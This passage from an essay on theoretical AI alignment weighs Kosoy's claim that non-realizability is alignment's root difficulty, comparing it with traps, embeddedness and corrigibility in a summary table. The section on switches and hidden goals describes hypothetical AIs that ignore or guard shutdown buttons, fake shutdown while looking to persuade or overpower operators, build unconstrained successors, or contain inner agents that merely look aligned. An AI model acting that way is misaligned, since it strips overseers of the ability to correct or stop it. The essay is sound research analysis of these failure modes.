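Reflective oracles solve this by making the problem realizable. But agents with such oracles still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the agents would treat improvements to themselves. Kosoy's claim therefore fits self-prediction better than self-improvement.

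### Switches and hidden goals

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people modify it or switch it off. In Carey's game, an AI ignored the off switch because a programmer's error had given it a false belief about rewards. A grain of truth doesn't help if the AI has the wrong goal. Even with a perfect model of the world, such an AI would ignore the switch, and it would be better at avoiding shutdown because it would know exactly who might press the switch and when.

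One proposed solution even makes the AI's hypotheses *less* accurate. The AI plans as if its shutdown button did nothing, so it has no reason to guard the button. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the AI may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the AI otherwise. It might then pretend to shut down whenever they pressed the button, and look for ways to persuade or overpower them so that it could stop pretending. Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent similarly plans as if no mentor will ever take over. They expect it to be more robust because the trigger for the handover is inside the agent, but they admit that it might build a successor without this constraint.

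Kosoy doesn't treat corrigibility as a form of non-realizability. She calls it "not especially natural", thinks it will be hard to formalise, and is fairly pessimistic about plans that depend on it, though some weak versions might work. She prefers to call an AI aligned if it does what is best according to both the user's values and the user's beliefs. The AI may learn things the user doesn't know, as long as it starts from the same beliefs.

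She uses this standard to explain how trained models could develop their own goals. If an AI's initial beliefs are too different from the user's, it may settle on a hypothesis the user would never have accepted, and that hypothesis may contain an agent with its own plans. Demski and Garrabrant describe the danger without mentioning beliefs. Any search through a space rich enough to contain agents can find one whose goals differ from the searcher's, and that agent has a reason to look aligned. They classify this problem under subsystem alignment, separately from the problem of missing hypotheses.

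A grain of truth helps here only in proportion to its size, as Kosoy told Hubinger.

### The test in reverse

| Problem | Does it remain with a grain of truth? | If someone solved it, would non-realizability remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Traps | Yes | Yes. The Morse code messages fooled an agent whose class had no traps |
| Passwords and computing power | Yes | Yes. Two AIXI agents still can't model each other |
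| Values about unobserved things | Yes | Yes. Knowing what matters doesn't reveal how the world works |
| Cartesian privilege | Yes | Yes. A description of the universe from outside can be incomplete too |
| Which systems are agents | Yes | Yes. One can recognise an agent without being able to predict it |
| Logical uncertainty | Not if the grain of truth covers mathematics | Mostly not, if the world is computable. The agent could name the world's program and act well without knowing its output |
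| Self-prediction | No | Yes. The rest of the world is still too big |
| Self-improvement | Probably | Yes, for the same reason |
| Corrigibility | Yes | Yes. A willing AI can do harm before anyone stops it |
| Trained models with their own goals | Yes, unless the truth has a large weight | Yes. An honest predictor can overlook a hazard |

Of these problems, only logical uncertainty is nearly the same as non-realizability. Self-prediction depends on non-realizability but is a narrower problem. Most of the others and non-realizability don't depend on each other.

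This damages the root thesis less than it seems to, because Kosoy lists traps and unobserved values separately from non-realizability. Her claim was about agents that reason about their world, themselves, their predictors and each other. It is partly right about those agents, with the $5 note as the clearest exception. But anyone who claims that non-realizability is the root of alignment's difficulties in general has to explain the "yes" in nearly every row of the middle column.

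Embeddedness is a better candidate for the central obstacle. Because an agent is smaller than its world and part of it, it can't represent that world in full detail, can't work out everything its hypotheses imply, and has to model itself. But embeddedness doesn't explain traps, because Alexei, who isn't part of the video game he plays, would still face the same two buttons if the game didn't let him save.

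### Kosoy's reply

People often ask Kosoy why a problem she studies, such as non-realizability or Cartesian privilege, matters for alignment. Her main answer in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* applies to every fundamental question about agents. She argues that alignment is probably too small a target to hit while any part of agency is unexplained.

This argument answers the objection that non-realizability doesn't matter because other problems exist. But it applies equally well to traps and unobserved values, so it can't show that non-realizability matters more than they do.

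The argument also assumes that designers must succeed on the first attempt. If an AI reliably accepted correction, they could learn from their mistakes and try again, so a gap in their understanding would be less dangerous. Corrigibility would then matter more than its place on a list of equally necessary problems suggests. Kosoy's pessimism about corrigibility is therefore an important part of her case, but she supports it only briefly, saying that the concept is unnatural and so hard to formalise.

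Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her agenda leads to a solution, but she finds it much harder to say whether the solution will arrive in time, and in 2023 she wrote that most of the work was still ahead. If time is short, problems with useful partial answers should get higher priority. Asking for help is a partial answer to traps, and a hospital or a car maker can use a rough version of it now by having a surgeon or a driver ready to take over. A regret bound for an idealised agent with incomplete hypotheses has no such immediate use.

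On the other hand, the research on traps is a reason not to put off non-realizability for long. Kosoy's advisor protects an agent whose hypotheses include the truth. Her regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents don't require that assumption, but they cover only problems without traps. An AI in the open world will face traps and non-realizability at once. The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs covers both, but only for an agent that no computer can run.
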